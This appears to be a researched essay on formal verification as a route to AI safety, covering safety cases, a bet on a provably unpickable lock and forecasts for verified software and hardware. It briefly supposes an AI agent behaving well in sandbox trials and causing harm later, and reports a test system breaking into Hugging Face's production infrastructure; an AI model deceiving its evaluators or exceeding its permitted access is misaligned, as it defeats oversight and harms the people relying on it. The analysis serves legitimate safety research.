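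If the agent can cause harm only when at least one claim is false, the risk is at most the sum of the four figures, 8.1 per cent, even if the failures are connected. Making the proof perfect would reduce the total only to 8 per cent, while halving the reviewers' failure rate would reduce it to 5.6 per cent. A developer with this table would spend any extra money on better reviews. Someone who looked only at the proof would see a risk of 0.1 per cent and might think no more work was needed.

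The figures in a real safety case are often little better than guesses, and the people who write it usually want their product approved. They may also forget a claim, just as someone writing a specification can forget a requirement. A red team can help if it is asked to look for missing claims as well as to break the system.

Omohundro and Tegmark's warning about fabricated evidence also applies to safety cases. A clever enough agent may behave well in every sandbox trial and cause harm later, which would make the 5 per cent figure worthless. It can't fool a correct proof checker this way, which is a good reason to rely on proof wherever a claim would otherwise depend on the AI's own behaviour. The other claims still need other support, because no proof can show that staff will keep the sandbox closed.

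ARIA's position is now close to the critics'. It warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use. It therefore judges projects by their whole "assurance case" and asks the red team to attack all of it. A red team could succeed without finding any error in a proof, for example by showing that a company would have to switch off a verified component to install its monthly updates.

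## How was the bet on an unpickable lock set up, and where does it stand?

One project on the 2024 list is to design a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest simulating locks and the ways people pick them, then verifying human designs and having AI generate new ones. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail. Goldhaber took the bet. A verified lock would need a proof about real metal parts, and many skilled people would enjoy trying to pick it.

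### How people pick locks

Many front doors have a pin-tumbler lock. The keyhole is in a metal cylinder, the plug, which has to turn inside a fixed housing for the lock to open. Several holes, often five, run from the housing into the plug. Each hole contains two pins, one above the other, and a spring that pushes them down. Without a key, the upper pins lie partly in the housing and partly in the plug, so the plug can't turn. The right key lifts each pair until the gap between the two pins is level with the edge of the plug, so that no pin crosses the edge and the plug can turn.

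If each of the five cuts on a key can be any of six depths, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys. But a lock picker has to test at most 5 × 6 = 30 positions, because they can tell when each pin is right. The holes never line up perfectly, so when the picker twists the plug gently, one pin jams before the others. The picker lifts it with a thin tool until it clears the edge and the plug turns slightly. Then another pin jams, and the picker repeats the process.

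Some attacks need no skill. Omohundro mentions the bump key, which has all its cuts filed down. An attacker puts it in the lock and taps it with a mallet, which makes the upper pins jump, and for an instant the plug can turn.

To prevent picking, Omohundro proposes separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. Today's locks do both at once, and pickers exploit this. He wants designs in which no part an attacker can reach reveals any information about the correct key.

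Suppose the key pushes five sliders into position. Turning a handle closes a shutter over the keyhole, clamps the sliders, and only then presses a comb against them. If all five are right, the comb drops in and the door opens. If any is wrong, the handle stops, and turning it back resets the sliders. The picker can't touch the sliders while the comb is pressing on them, so they can't tell from a failed attempt which slider was wrong. At ten seconds per key, trying all 7,776 possible keys would take about 22 hours. With eight sliders there are about 1.7 million keys, and trying them all would take more than six months.

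A small design mistake could ruin this. If the teeth of the comb met the sliders one after another, the handle would turn a little further for each correct slider, and a picker who measured its angle would again need at most 30 attempts. The angle would be a side channel, like the loading times that reveal secrets in a Spectre attack, and a proof that left it out would not cover this attack.

### From a drawing to three metal locks

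Dougherty (2024), in *What's the deal with evals*, sketches one route to a verified lock. Somebody expresses the relevant physics in formal logic, builds a library of mechanical parts with rules for how they fit together, and uses that library to build a toolkit for designing locks. A person or a language model then designs a lock with the toolkit. The theorem to prove is that nobody can open the lock without its key, whatever they do to it. Somebody then writes a "nasty gazillion line Lean proof" and has the lock manufactured.

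Dougherty considers the physics and the library of parts to be the real research and the rest "just showing off". Mistakes in them also do the most damage. If the physics is too coarse, because pickers can exploit a finer effect, most of the library has to be thrown away. Each change to the lock's design also breaks most of the proof. AI models have since made proofs much easier to redo, at least for short programs, but easier proofs don't help anyone find out which physical effects matter to a lock picker.

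The proof also has to hold for locks as a factory makes them. Suppose neighbouring depths on the key are 0.5 mm apart, and the comb accepts a slider that is within *c* mm of its correct position. Wear and manufacturing errors can shift a slider by up to *e* mm. The designer must make *c* at least *e* to guarantee that the right key works, and less than 0.5 − *e* to guarantee that a key with one cut a step too deep fails. If *e* is 0.1 mm, *c* can be anything from 0.1 mm to just under 0.4 mm. If years of use raise *e* to 0.3 mm, no value satisfies both conditions, and the lock may reject its own key or accept a wrong one. The theorem therefore needs a limit on *e*, and someone has to measure whether real locks stay within it.

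This calculation treats the parts as rigid, but a picker might push hard enough to bend a slider, or might shake or freeze the lock. The designers would have to model each of these attacks or state that their threat model excludes it.

For proponents, a lock is about the most favourable test of Dickson's doubts about physical guarantees, because it has few parts and people can measure them all. A verified lock would refute the strongest version of that objection, but would provide little evidence about guarantees involving viruses or human bodies.

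### What counts as picking?

One participant in the discussion asked whether a pick could be an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth. Omohundro replied that he would like designs that resist such a device too. For the most critical infrastructure, he would want security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics.

Once the adjustable device has taken the shape of the right key, it arguably is the right key, so the theorem in Dougherty's sketch still holds even though most people would say that somebody had picked the lock. A robot that tries every possible key raises the same problem. A better theorem would add that a failed attempt reveals only that the key tried is wrong. This resembles the confidentiality property proved for seL4 and formalizes Omohundro's separation between reading and checking. The adjustable device would then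 be no better than guessing, and the designers could make guessing slow by increasing the number of possible keys.

While Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber were negotiating, another participant advised them to define picking first. This participant assumed that it should count if a device opened the lock without damaging it, even by a mechanical trick that nobody would associate with lock picking. A robot arm taking the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket, the participant assumed, should not count. Somebody else replied that any specification will have holes its writers didn't anticipate, so finding a good definition is a large part of the project, and an arbiter should judge whatever definition the designers choose. The first participant answered that a loose discussion would be enough to check that both sides had the same thing in mind.

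The two sides could have ruled on the known cases in a few lines, even though nobody can write the complete definition before there is a design. The terms they settled on don't mention any of these cases. The terms require a lock design with at least a thousand secure keys, and a robot that tries one key every ten seconds would get through a thousand in under three hours. The arbiter might then have to decide whether the robot had picked the lock.

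### The offer and the terms

Hatfield-Dodds told the audience of *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he had maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to find errors in Python programs by trying randomised inputs. In August 2024, in reply to the project list, he offered to stake up to $10,000 of his own money at odds of up to 10 to 1, so anyone who wanted the full amount would have to risk at least $1,000. The bets had to be placed by the end of 2024 and would normally be settled by the end of 2026, because he was wary of very long-term bets.

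He offered to bet against two projects, the library of machine-learning methods and the lock. He predicted that nobody would try to build the lock, that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that somebody would pick it. He was also willing to bet against the other physical projects on the list if both sides could agree on what would count as success.

Omohundro declined, saying that he was not into betting and had claimed only that the projects should happen, not that they would. He didn't think they would be easy, but he saw no huge barriers. His refusal is consistent, since a person can think a project is possible and still expect nobody to fund it. But it means the bet tests only Goldhaber's forecast.

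Goldhaber agreed that the lock was a compact crux and said that he would like to take the bet. Hatfield-Dodds then proposed rules for settling it, which come to the following once the stakes are filled in:

| Result | Goldhaber | Hatfield-Dodds |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 there is no formally verified lock design, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or there are fewer than three consistent physical locks | Loses $1,000 | Wins $1,000 |
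| Somebody picks a verified lock | Loses $1,000 | Wins $1,000 |
| By the end of 2027 experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Wins $10,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| It is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or nobody made a credible attempt to pick one | Gives $500 to charity | Gives $5,000 to charity |

Hatfield-Dodds suggested an open challenge at Defcon, a large hacker conference, as an example of a credible attempt.

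Goldhaber questioned the need for three locks. He would consider a single prototype built with the approach an important experiment, even if its builder couldn't work out how to manufacture it at scale. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock is hardly usable if nobody can make a second one, and that spare copies would help if somebody bent a part a few hours into a public challenge and the key stopped working. Goldhaber accepted this reasoning.

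Hatfield-Dodds had added that he would treat "this case" as neutral, because it would be only a partial attempt. He may have meant any single prototype, or only one damaged during the challenge. If a team builds only one excellent verified lock, he wins $1,000 under the original rule but loses $5,000 under the broader reading of his remark.

His other conditions were easier to accept. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, though the team doesn't have to manufacture a lock for each. The pickers must also have access to the design in advance. For the arbiter he nominated Raemon, a member of the team that runs the LessWrong forum. Raemon knew little about the field and expected to defer to a majority vote of that team. Hatfield-Dodds has settled at least one other bet through a third party. He announced that Eliezer Yudkowsky had confirmed his win, and he asked the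 loser to donate the winnings to a charitable fund.

When Hatfield-Dodds asked about the "size" of the bet, Goldhaber at first thought he meant the number of locks. They then agreed that Goldhaber would stake $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

### What the odds imply

Let *p* be the probability that Goldhaber wins, and ignore the neutral outcome for now. On average he gains 10,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, so he breaks even when *p* is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds makes money on average only if his chance of winning is more than 10/11, or about 90.9 per cent.

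Goldhaber could therefore take the bet while expecting to lose it, as Dougherty pointed out in 2024. If both men were betting to make money, one thought the chance of a verified, unpicked lock was above 9.1 per cent and the other thought it was below. Their estimates could have been as close as 10 and 8 per cent, so the bet doesn't show that one man was a believer and the other a sceptic.

Let *n* be the probability of the neutral outcome, and count money given to charity as lost. Goldhaber's average gain becomes 11,000*p* + 500*n* − 1,000 dollars. Hatfield-Dodds's becomes 1,000 − 11,000*p* − 6,000*n*. If *n* is 10 per cent, Goldhaber breaks even at a *p* of about 8.6 per cent, slightly lower than before. Hatfield-Dodds now needs *p* below 3.6 per cent to gain on average. If *n* is above one in six, he loses money on average even if Goldhaber has no chance of winning.

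Hatfield-Dodds himself suggested the neutral outcome, so he presumably thought it was very unlikely or didn't mind giving the money away. That outcome requires somebody to make the locks, or appear to have made them, and he expected nobody to get that far.

It also creates an odd incentive. If three verified locks exist at the end of 2026 and nobody tries to pick them, Hatfield-Dodds gives away $5,000. If experts try, he either wins $1,000 or loses $10,000, which is better for him on average only if their chance of success is above about 45 per cent. Someone in his position who thought the locks were good would therefore expect to lose less by discouraging the experts from trying. Goldhaber has the opposite incentive, because he does better on average if they try, unless their chance of success is above about 95 per cent. Nothing suggests that either man would act on these incentives, but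 a bet between strangers should remove them, for instance by having both sides agree on the pickers and pay them in advance.

### The position in October 2026

By April 2025 Goldhaber had told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical devices to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might achieve.

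"Below 10 per cent" is very close to the break-even point, so we can't tell from it whether he still thought he had a good bet. At 9.5 per cent, he would gain $45 on average, and at 5 per cent he would lose $450. The reason he gave, which was the lack of a project and not any technical obstacle, is more informative.

Neither man had announced a result in the discussion by July 2026, and the first deadline is now less than three months away. If no team has produced a verified design and three locks by then, Hatfield-Dodds wins immediately, without the 2027 stage. A team that started today could use AI models that write proofs far better than those of 2024, but it would still need the formal mechanics and the library of parts, and it would have to get the locks made before the new year.

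A lock already marketed as "unpickable" wouldn't win the bet for Goldhaber, because the terms require a formally verified design. The history of such claims is still relevant to the 2027 stage. In 1790 Joseph Bramah's London firm put a lock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Nobody did for about sixty years, until the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened it in 1851 after some 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. A weekend-long challenge would have ended before he succeeded. The bet requires "credible" attempts but sets no minimum time, so a verified lock could win Goldhaber $10,000 and still be picked in 2028 by someone who spent longer on it.

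### Infeasible or merely unfunded?

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build the lock, that would be weak evidence against provable safety, though many people will take it as a defeat. Suppose an observer is undecided between a critic, who gives the verified lock a 2 per cent chance of appearing on time, and a proponent, who gives it 15 per cent. If the lock doesn't appear, the observer's confidence in the critic should rise only from 50 to 54 per cent, because both expected this result. If the lock did appear and survived, that would be much stronger evidence, and confidence in the proponent should rise from 50 to 88 per cent.

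There are also innocent explanations for the lack of a project. Goldhaber and Omohundro had advised against building much with current AI tools. When somebody accused the field of producing vaporware, meaning products that developers announce but never deliver, Goldhaber replied that no researcher he knew of had promised a significant project in 2024, and that several thought conceptual work should come first. He admitted there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said ARIA and others were funding many projects that should serve as tests. ARIA has since shifted its applications money to cybersecurity, which makes funding for a mechanical project harder to find.

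The stake was also too small to pay for the work, and Dougherty joked about "the army of postdocs that $9,999 can buy". Ten thousand dollars buys perhaps a month of an engineer's time, whereas the original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years.

But lack of money is only a partial excuse. Funders may have stayed away because they expected the project to fail, or thought a lock would teach them too little for the price. If advocates regard the lock as a fair test of their approach and still can't persuade anyone to fund it, that is some evidence of how hard informed people think it is. Hatfield-Dodds had also explicitly included the possibility that nobody would try, so it would be fair to win that way.

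The bet is hard to interpret because it combines two questions, whether anyone will seriously try to build the verified lock and whether they would succeed. One person might put the chance of a serious attempt at 10 per cent and its chance of success at 50 per cent. Another might reverse those numbers. Both would give the lock a 5 per cent chance, though they disagree widely about whether engineers could build it.

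A bet conditional on a registered attempt would distinguish the person who expects half of all attempts to succeed from the person who expects one in ten to succeed. Someone would have to register a team, a budget and a threat model, and if nobody did so by a set date, both sides would keep their money. Once an attempt was registered, at the stakes Goldhaber accepted, the person who expects half to succeed would gain $4,500 on average, and the other would gain $100. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss such a condition, and Goldhaber said at the start that he would think about conditions of this kind, but the final terms contain none.

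Registration would need rules. Without a minimum budget, someone could make the approach look bad by registering a hopeless attempt. Teams might also register only when they had nearly finished, which would make such projects look easier than they are. A second bet, on whether anyone registers, would keep the part of Hatfield-Dodds's forecast that the condition removes.

Deadlines cause a related problem. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, discusses people who make a prescient bet but lose it on a technicality in the rules. If a team finishes three excellent locks in February 2027, Goldhaber will lose even though he was right about what engineers can do. The two men could have reduced this risk by making smaller, separate bets on a formal library of mechanical parts, a verified design, three working locks and the result of a public challenge. If the project then stopped after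 the library, a later team would know that the library, which Dougherty considers the real research, was possible and that the remaining work mostly needed funding.

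## When do researchers expect large verified systems, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Goldhaber kept the lock bet open because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might achieve. Hopes of this kind often combine three forecasts: when AI will prove theorems as well as an expert, when developers will have verified large pieces of software, and when anyone will be able to guarantee safety in the physical world or in society. These forecasts need separate dates because skill at proving theorems doesn't settle what a compiler should do, and verifying a compiler doesn't show that physical parts, such as a vehicle's tyres, are safe.

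### Theorem proving in about two years

In August 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years, which meant roughly August 2026. They didn't report a poll or define that level, but the forecast did well.

That month, Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of the work came with proofs that anyone could download and check in minutes. Universities expect roughly this kind of new result from a doctoral student. However, the count doesn't include problems the model tried and failed to solve, and every model failed on some of the software projects in the Vero benchmark. A forecaster who meant that AI would prove most theorems a specialist could prove, once somebody had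 stated them, was about right, but one who meant that AI would take over a specialist's whole project was too early.

Goldhaber and Omohundro also thought that in about two years AI might be able to build an industrial controller in an afternoon. In the Vero tests, the best agent completed most projects within 90 minutes each, so the speed they forecast was about right for some software. But an industrial controller needs a model of the factory, and none of those projects needed one.

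### The scenario for 2025

The same document describes a "potential positive scenario" for 2025. Groups would fine-tune Llama 4, an open model Meta had not yet released, to write verified software and hardware. Other people would give the model their documentation and code, and it would return fast, provably secure replacements. Software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Chipmakers would use the model to design verified chips, and governments would sign treaties enforced by hardware.

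None of this happened in 2025. Goldhaber and Omohundro gave the scenario no probability, so it was not strictly a prediction, but its date was far too early. In September 2025 the best model still failed most of the short Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. That December the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann observed that a human specialist still had to guide AI through writing proofs.

A result from October 2026 comes much closer. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with random inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, compared with about 200,000 for the original seL4 proof. Unlike the Lean proofs about Rust programs, they concern the compiled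 code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

The 2025 scenario still differs from this in two ways. First, Claude proved properties of existing libraries, whereas in the scenario AI replaces them. A replacement has to preserve everything users rely on in the old program, and often nobody has written that down. Second, security properties are weaker than correctness, because a library can keep an attacker out and still calculate the wrong answer.

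### At least five to ten years

One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that, even with powerful AI, the work would take at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. If he was right, most of the work would come too late, because even a five-year project begun in August 2024 would finish in August 2029, at about the time superhuman AI arrived.

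Nobody can score this reply yet, and it will be hard to score later because it assumes an effort that hasn't begun. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money. ARIA's £59m is well under one per cent of that. If no government ever pays for such a project, the absence of verified infrastructure in 2034 won't show that the participant was right about how long the work takes.

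The participant accepted Omohundro's point that AI would do most of the labour, but didn't expect labour to be the main bottleneck. Programmers would also have to change how they work, and a great deal of infrastructure, much of it physical, would have to be upgraded. Proofs have since become cheap to produce, which makes Omohundro's point about labour more convincing but does little to address the participant's two concerns.

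### Three targets for the end of 2027

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of a RAND report on verified infrastructure, gave a much more specific forecast. He put the probability of each of three results by the end of 2027 at over 80 per cent: proofs that the compilers Clang and GCC are correct, a proof that Linux contains no memory errors, and a proof of a whole chip inside a major hardware company. All three targets are part of the computing infrastructure that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say everybody relies on.

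If each result has a probability of at least 80 per cent, the chance of getting all three is at least 40 per cent, even if the results depend on one another. If they are independent and each has a probability of exactly 80 per cent, the chance is about 51 per cent. One miss would therefore be weak evidence against Irving's judgement, while three would be strong evidence.

| Target | Closest existing result | Main difference |
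|---|---|---|
| Clang and GCC are correct | CompCert, a verified C compiler | Clang and GCC are far larger and perform more optimisations |
| Linux has no memory errors | Security proofs for 123 libraries | A kernel controls the hardware and runs on several processors at once |
| A whole chip is correct | Proofs about parts of digital circuits | A chip combines many parts, and some of its faults are electrical |

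The compilers look hardest to verify. Clang and GCC each contain millions of lines of code that nobody designed for proof. Even CompCert, which was designed for proof, handles only a subset of C, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out. The same essay notes that researchers have verified the rules by which Rust prevents memory errors, but not the compiler that applies them.

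They also contain bugs, and the developers would have to fix every bug the theorem covers before finishing the proof. Fixing them would be useful in itself, as it was for seL4. An easier approach is to leave the compiler unverified and have a separate tool prove, for each program it compiles, that the output matches the source. A successful proof would protect the program's user equally well, but it wouldn't show that the compiler is correct for every program. A bet on Irving's forecast would need to specify whether this approach counts.

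Memory errors in Linux are a better target because one general specification covers most of the code. It requires that no part of the kernel read or write memory outside the area it has been given, or use an area after releasing it. The amount of proof needed is also no longer absurdly large. seL4's proof needed 23 lines for every line of code. At that rate, Linux's roughly 40 million lines would need 920 million lines of proof, about five times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. Linux might need less, because seL4's proof covered much more than memory errors. The comparison is rough, though, because lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent.

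Concurrency may be a bigger obstacle than length. Suppose one processor checks that a block of memory is still in use, another releases the block, and the first then writes to it. Each processor's code might be safe on its own, but a proof about Linux has to rule out every harmful order of such steps. Kraken is a model, written in Lean, of the x64 processors found in most PCs and servers. According to Lean FRO, it is intended for sequential software, which does one thing at a time. The project began after a workshop in December 2025.

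Hardware companies have the longest experience with proofs. The computer scientist Mike Gordon published a system for specifying and verifying hardware in 1983. In the 1990s, after a division error in its Pentium processor, Intel gave millions of dollars in grants to academic researchers in formal methods. A chipmaker can rarely repair a circuit after selling it, so it has a strong reason to pay for proofs beforehand. But a proof about a chip's digital design wouldn't rule out electrical effects such as Rowhammer. The forecast is also hard to judge because a company may keep a proof about its chip secret.

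Irving cautions that AI will write part of the specifications. His forecast could therefore come true even if some of the proofs establish less than people assume. This risk is smallest for memory errors, where the specification is a short general rule that experts can read, and largest for the compilers, where it must define nearly everything C allows. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 often failed to specify even short programs on its first attempt, although newer models may do better.

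### When will verification become ordinary?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects formal verification to "go mainstream in the foreseeable future". He gives no year and no measure of "mainstream", so his forecast is much harder to check than Irving's. He also finds it easy to imagine AI writing proofs without expert guidance within the next few years, and this is already coming true for short programs.

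His argument is mainly economic. Proving seL4 correct took about half a day of work per line of code, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. For most software, bugs cost less than proofs would. AI makes proofs cheaper and also more necessary, because people need some way to trust programs they haven't read.

Suppose bugs in a 10,000-line program will probably cost $500,000 over its lifetime. At seL4's original price of $362 a line, a proof would cost $3.6 million, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. If AI reduced the price to $10 a line, the proof would cost $100,000 and could save up to $500,000. But if users bear 90 per cent of the losses, the developer saves at most $50,000 and still has no financial reason to pay for the proof.

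Kleppmann mentions this problem, but it is more serious than he suggests. Cheaper proofs will persuade developers who bear the losses from their own mistakes, such as a cloud company that runs its own software. Where customers bear the losses, proofs may have to become much cheaper still, unless customers start asking for them or the law makes developers pay for those losses.

Verification is still a specialist's tool. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, rates programming tools by how ready they are for general use. Its page *Formal verification* places TLA+, a language for checking the design of a system, in the "Assess" category, meaning companies should explore it but not yet adopt it widely. The page says that coding agents have made TLA+ less work to use, but that teams still have to review the specifications. TLA+ also falls short of the verification Kleppmann predicted, because checking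 a design doesn't prove that the finished program follows it.

### The infrastructure that runs AI

Irving's RAND report, written with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt, is about whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). This is a narrower subject than the safety of AI as a whole, and the infrastructure can be verified without proving anything about a neural network.

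Keystone, which ARIA funds through its cybersecurity call, is an attempt to do this. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's aim as language-model serving software with machine-checked guarantees. Such software receives questions from many customers, runs them together on one graphics processor and returns the answers. If it mixes up two customers' data, a hospital's question about a patient could appear in another customer's answer.

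A useful specification might say that the answer one customer receives must not depend on what another customer typed. This is a confidentiality property like the one proved for seL4, and stating it does not require defining a good answer. The service would satisfy it even if the model gave both customers instructions for making a weapon. A proof that covered only the text of the answers would leave a side channel open, because a busy service may take longer to answer, and the delay reveals something about the other customers.

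Security experts give such work some priority, though not a high one. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop, with more than 20 people contributing in all. "Establish formal verification of security properties" came ninth among the ten most important areas. They describe it as building provable mechanisms that stop an AI from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI came first, and research on secure code generation came fifth.

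Formal verification falls outside the top six areas in their separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, which a library of security resources leads. The sample was small, and a few different participants could have changed the order. Some of the co-authors work for companies that would gain from the recommendations. Everett Smith, for example, co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper lists formal verification among the recommendations that could help that company. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

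### No date for physical and social safety

None of these forecasts gives a date for proofs that a DNA synthesiser is harmless or that a society is safe from AI. Dickson expected little help from AI with such proofs before superintelligence, and ARIA has turned from physical systems to cybersecurity. Proofs about the 123 libraries don't help researchers model a virus, so the success of the software forecasts gives little reason to expect guarantees about physical systems soon.

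Social systems add another difficulty. One participant in the 2024 discussion doubted that anybody could formalise what makes a society good, because philosophers agree so little about human values. The participant also didn't expect philosophy to advance fast enough. Omohundro agreed that people shouldn't try to settle all these questions now, and suggested starting with precise rules for particular institutions, such as prediction markets and quadratic voting.

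In quadratic voting, people receive a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits. Someone with 18 credits can cast four votes, using 16 credits. Programmers could prove that the software always deducts the right number of credits. But if the same person registers twice, with nine credits under each name, they can cast three votes under each, or six in total. The election would be unfair even though the proof would still be valid. Preventing this requires a reliable way to tell that two registrations belong to one person, which depends on officials and documents outside the program.

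### What still takes time once proofs are cheap

Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications, which he considers much easier. He hopes AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language. This is reasonable for a new program with a clear purpose, but an old program is harder to specify because its users may depend on behaviour its developers never intended. Somebody has to decide which unintended behaviours to keep, and an AI that writes the specification from the code will tend to preserve all of them, including the mistakes.

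Two valid proofs can also rest on incompatible models, a problem that Galois, a formal-methods company, calls "Formal Babel". In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer has no defined result. Suppose a programmer writes a check that stops the program if *x* + 1 is not greater than *x*. In a model where the result wraps round to the lowest possible value, the check catches the overflow and the program stops safely. But a compiler that follows the C standard may assume that overflow never happens and remove the check as unnecessary. A proof that the program is safe under the wraparound model and a proof that the compiler follows the C standard can then both be valid, even though the compiled program is unsafe.

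Galois wants each major language to have a single formal definition that every tool can share, from the source code down to the hardware. It also wants compilers that carry proofs and still match the speed of today's products. The company would probably benefit from the work it recommends, but today's tools do use incompatible definitions. AI can write many of the definitions and translations. Getting rival groups to agree on one definition is slower, particularly when each has years of proofs that depend on its own.

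Many verifiers use a program that turns code and its specification into formulas for the prover, but Lean FRO reported in June 2026 that this method had not yet scaled in proof assistants. Such formulas can grow quickly. Suppose a program replaces *x* by *x* + *x* thirty times, and the specification limits the final value. A simple tool works backwards, writing *x* + *x* wherever *x* appears, so the formula contains *x* twice after one step, four times after two, and more than a billion times after thirty. Naming each intermediate value avoids this growth, but larger programs need many such improvements. Claude's proofs about the libraries show that AI can already produce proofs about compiled code in bulk, though the proofs are long, at 1.5 million lines per library.

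Replacing hardware takes longer than replacing software. Omohundro gave the example of Sinkclose, a flaw reported in August 2024 that affects AMD processors going back to 2006. An attacker who exploits it can infect a computer so deeply that the owner may have to throw it away. Proving that a new processor is secure would not protect the ones already in use. If a verified chip went on sale in January 2028 and a company replaced its servers every five years, the company might still be using unverified chips at the end of 2032. Equipment in power stations often stays in service much longer.

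New data centres could be an exception, since their builders don't have to replace old machines, as a hospital with twenty years of accumulated computers would. Omohundro was struck by how fast technology companies were building them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect AI models from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols between the parts.

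Changing how people work may take longest, if Omohundro is right that it will require disasters caused by AI. In 2024 the prediction market Manifold gave a 29 per cent chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. During a test of its hacking abilities in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This could plausibly count as a warning shot, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so the shock was much smaller than the power grid collapse Goldhaber and Omohundro had in mind.

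Later proposals were also modest. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) warns of acute risk from ageing software and faster AI-assisted attacks. It recommends technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to produce guidance for operators who want to start using AI to assess their software. This implies that many operators have yet to look for the flaws that a proof would rule out.

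Known flaws can't always be fixed in time. In August 2024 Omohundro cited a Politico report that hackers had found vulnerabilities in American voting machines too late to repair them before the election. A verified replacement would have faced the same problem, because officials would still have had to approve and install it in thousands of polling places.
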